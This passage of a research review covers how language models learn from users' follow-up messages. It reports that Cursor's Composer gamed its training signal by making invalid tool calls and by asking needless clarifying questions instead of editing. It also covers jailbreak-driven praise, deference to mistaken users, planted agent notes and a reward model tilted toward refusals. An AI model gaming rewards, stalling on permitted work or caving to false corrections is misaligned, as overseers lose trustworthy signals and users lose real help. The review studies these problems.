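Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Liu and colleagues count any request for detail missing from the first answer as feedback, while *WildReward* includes related follow-up questions in its neutral group. The hand-labelled sample is also small and consists mostly of long conversations, where feedback is more common. Jin and colleagues found that 83 per cent of messages after the fifth turn were retries with feedback. Human readers agree fairly well but not completely on what counts as feedback. In Liu and colleagues' study, two readers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

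### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from what a complaint says than from the fact that someone complained. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, replace them in two ways. In one, it saw only the original request. In the other, it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. MT-Bench is a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex ones. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

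| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. If so, the model had learned to treat other users' added requirements as part of every task.

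They also had a reward model compare the two kinds of replacement on LMSYS conversations, and the result fits this. The model preferred the replacement written with the complaint in 19 per cent of pairs when it saw only the original request, but in 48 per cent when it also saw the complaint. Meeting a requirement that the user added in the second message doesn't make a reply a better answer to the first.

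Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges instead. They planted one error in each of a set of good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of the inactive ones. A model then revised the answer, with or without a comment on the error. The table shows how often the revision fixed it, in per cent:

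| What the reviser reads besides the request and the answer | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| A statement that something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even a bare "that's wrong" helped, and more detailed comments helped more. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision written with a comment had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. It chose the corrected one 81 per cent of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both, but only 55 per cent when Gemini 3 Flash had. Models seem to have trouble recognising corrections that they couldn't have made themselves. They also favoured changes of style over changes of substance.

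This is convincing for planted errors, where the automatic check for a fix agreed well with human annotators (kappa 0.81). On real conversations the agreement was poor (0.24), so the similar pattern there is much less certain. The study also tested revision, not training.

A model judged that only 47.9 per cent of the paper's real feedback comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86 per cent of its verdicts. One of the other comments came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That comment is useful to an assistant that remembers this user, but training on it as a general correction would teach the assistant to give a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for pasta.

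### Training directly on the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the feedback in SDPO, the self-distillation method, without first sorting feedback from new instructions. The self-teacher's prompt contains the conversation and that message, introduced as "a future user message" that should guide the answer. As before, a token that the message makes less likely gets a negative advantage. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies "I said YES or NO only." Training then penalises the words after "YES".

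The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups. An earlier project had selected these conversations because they contained feedback. As a check, they also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations drawn at random:

| Test | Before | After, selected conversations | After, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
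| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult prompts) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and smaller still without the selection. But the method needs no labels, and unselected conversations did little harm.

If a user asks for an email and then changes the task by typing "What is 27\*4?", the advantages are close to zero, since the question has no bearing on how the self-teacher would write the email. This is the method's main protection against unrelated messages, although the evidence for it is a small set of illustrative examples.

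"Now do it in French" is harder because it concerns the same text. Suppose the model begins its answer in English with a probability of 99 per cent, and the message lowers this to 5 per cent. The first English word then gets an advantage of $\log(0.05/0.99) \approx -3.0$, and training pushes the model towards French for a user who wrote in English and had good reason to expect English. The self-teacher may treat the French version as a second answer that follows the English one, but nothing in the method requires it to.

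The paper's examples suggest that it often won't. After "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", informal words in the draft email such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as a success, because the model will write more formal work emails in future. They are right if the user always wants formal emails, but the same message could come from someone who wanted a friendly draft for a colleague and then a formal version for a client.

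The method also adapted quickly to a single simulated user. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short and casual answers, the user preferred the trained model to the original more than 85 per cent of the time. However, the prompt for the simulated user allowed only reactions to the last answer, so the experiment contained no messages that changed the task.

### Splitting a message into parts

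Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, judge each part of a message against the original request. Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be all the answers that fully satisfy the request $x$, and let $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ be those that also have the property $c$ that the user mentions. Their method, SLIFT, has the model put each part into one of three classes:

- It is a Fix if $\mathcal{V}(x;c) = \mathcal{V}(x)$, meaning that every satisfactory answer would have had the property anyway.
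- It is a Spec if $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ is smaller than $\mathcal{V}(x)$ but not empty, so that the property narrows the choice among satisfactory answers.
- It is a Null if it is vague, conflicts with the request or asks for something separate.

By these rules, "shorter, please" is a Fix if the answer broke a limit set in the request, and otherwise a Spec. "Now do it in French" is probably a Null. "That's wrong" is probably a Null too, because it names no property. SLIFT would then learn nothing from it, although the planted-error experiment suggests that even this little information helps.

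SLIFT trains the model's default behaviour on the Fixes, again by self-distillation. It uses the Specs to train a second component that reads the request and the model's draft and decides whether to leave the draft alone or suggest a change. Nulls have no effect.

In the selected WildChat messages that Li and colleagues used, the classes made up 19, 43 and 38 per cent of the parts for Qwen3-8B, so only 19 per cent described something the first answer should have contained. The share that should apply to everyone was much higher in the planted-error study, at 47.9 per cent, but that study used a looser standard.

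The test of SLIFT used MemoryBench, where a model receives feedback from simulated users on one set of tasks and then faces new ones. Qwen3-8B's average score was 49.2 before training, 49.6 after SDPO on whole messages and 55.9 after SLIFT. Ministral3-14B rose from 49.8 to 53.2 with SLIFT, but only to 51.1 when Fixes and Specs both changed its default behaviour. Part of SLIFT's advantage may come from the extra chance to revise each answer. The simulated feedback was also unusually good. Another model rated 97 per cent of it as specific and usable, compared with about half of the real feedback.

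### When an agent writes the comment down

An agent can store a comment and reread it on every run instead of being trained on it, which in effect makes the comment a standing instruction. If a user reviews a coding agent's work and says "use tabs, not spaces", and the agent copies the sentence into the project's rules file, the user can expect the agent to follow it from then on.

In Reflexion, an early example from 2023, a language-model agent writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads the note before trying again. The paper reports that the agent solved 91 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, without any change to the model's weights. The agent used its notes mainly to retry the same problem, so they hardly needed to apply to others. Later systems tried to store more general lessons. ExpeL compares successes with failures and extracts insights from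 the difference, and Voyager saves working code as reusable skills.

Li and colleagues also gave the MemoryBench feedback to four recent memory systems, which organise and retrieve notes from past interactions while the model's weights stay fixed. The average scores on new tasks were:

| System | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| A-Mem | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| ReMem | 46.4 | 46.9 |
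| MemOS | 46.3 | 47.0 |
| MemoryOS | 43.0 | 43.4 |

All four lowered the average, though some helped on particular groups of tasks. The researchers who reported this have a competing method, and larger models might make better use of notes. TellOnce more than halved violations of users' preferences on one set of coding tasks. But it stores each correction with its conditions and exceptions, and the later tasks called for the same preferences users had already stated. Stored comments seem to help when the system applies them in the right situations, and can otherwise distract the model.

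Tayal and colleagues point out that a mistake in an agent's saved notes spreads to later tasks, that notes go out of date, and that an attacker may plant one to change how the agent behaves in later sessions. A person can read a rules file and delete the bad line, which is one advantage over training.

Feedback quality matters as much for stored notes as for training. In an experiment with fixed-weight agents, *Learning on the Job* (2026) supplies feedback after each task, either as one bit indicating whether the final database is correct or in a fuller form that contains the right answer. Real customers usually can't inspect the database, but both forms of feedback are accurate by design, so the experiment can test whether an agent can learn from such feedback separately from how noisy it is.

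### Polite, hostile and mistaken users

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated very small assistants that attempt 30 tasks a day and train each night on the attempts that a judge accepts. In one set of runs, the judge was a separate model that saw only the user's request and reaction. The first version of this judge interpreted "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. With the second version, three of five assistants on a simulated shopping site collapsed after the first night's training included failed attempts that users had reacted to politely.

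A judge with a low error rate can still let many failures into the lessons. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 3 of its 30 daily tasks, and the judge accepts all three successes and 3 per cent of the failures. It will accept about 0.8 failures a day, so about a fifth of the lessons will come from failures. Across 97 two-week runs, the assistant tended to end up worse when failures made up a larger share of the lessons, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

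The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, and ignores the reaction if not. With this check, four of five assistants performed nearly as well for two weeks as one trained on the true outcomes. They then fell behind because they had too few lessons, though those lessons were still accurate. By day 60 they were no better than assistants that judged themselves.

In a customer-service test where customers saw the conversation but not the database, the judge interpreted their reactions correctly. Even so, in 80 per cent of the accepted attempts, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Interpreting reactions better can't solve this, because the customers didn't know that their tasks had failed.

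Ignoring unclear cases also risks teaching the learner to produce them. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, this training reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13 per cent. But *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the model exploited the signal. The training program at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures and has changed the reward for edits.

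Some users praise an answer because it is harmful. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and the user encouraged the model once it complied. Praise is rare, but a method that reinforces praised answers would reinforce these harmful answers too.

Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 labelled reactions from WildChat, after correcting about 572 labels where the user had objected to a justified refusal. The corrections changed fewer than one label in 300, but they raised the reward model's score from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent on a test of whether it prefers a refusal when the request is sensitive. They also lowered its score from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent on ordinary requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice, a drop that Peng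 and colleagues do not emphasise.

SDPO has no such filter, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish hostile messages from honest ones. When they reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. An attacker could exploit this rapid adaptation. They suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets messages, but did not test this.

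An honest user can be wrong. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." If the self-teacher defers to the user and its probability for "Canberra" falls from 95 to 30 per cent, the word gets an advantage of about −1.2, and training makes the right answer less likely for all users. If the self-teacher keeps its answer, little changes. SDPO can therefore turn a model's tendency to defer during one conversation into a permanent error.

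Jin and colleagues use follow-ups to rewrite answers, and they discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. This would probably catch the Sydney mistake, but it might miss subtler ones. It could also reject good corrections, since judges often fail to recognise corrections they couldn't have made themselves. Collecting messages from many people may reduce the effect of individual errors. Peng and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same amount of data did better when the data came from ten times as many users. Having more users doesn't help with errors that many of them share, such as the objections to refusals.

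Experiments on follow-up messages can easily miss a model's tendency to give in to mistaken objections. Jin and colleagues' simulated maths students commented only on solutions that contained an error, and in the planted-error study every comment described a real fault. A model that always gave in would do well on such data. Training and test sets would also need objections to correct answers, where the model should keep its answer and explain it. These would serve the same purpose as the near-scope prompts in C3PO, which teach a model where a comment doesn't apply.
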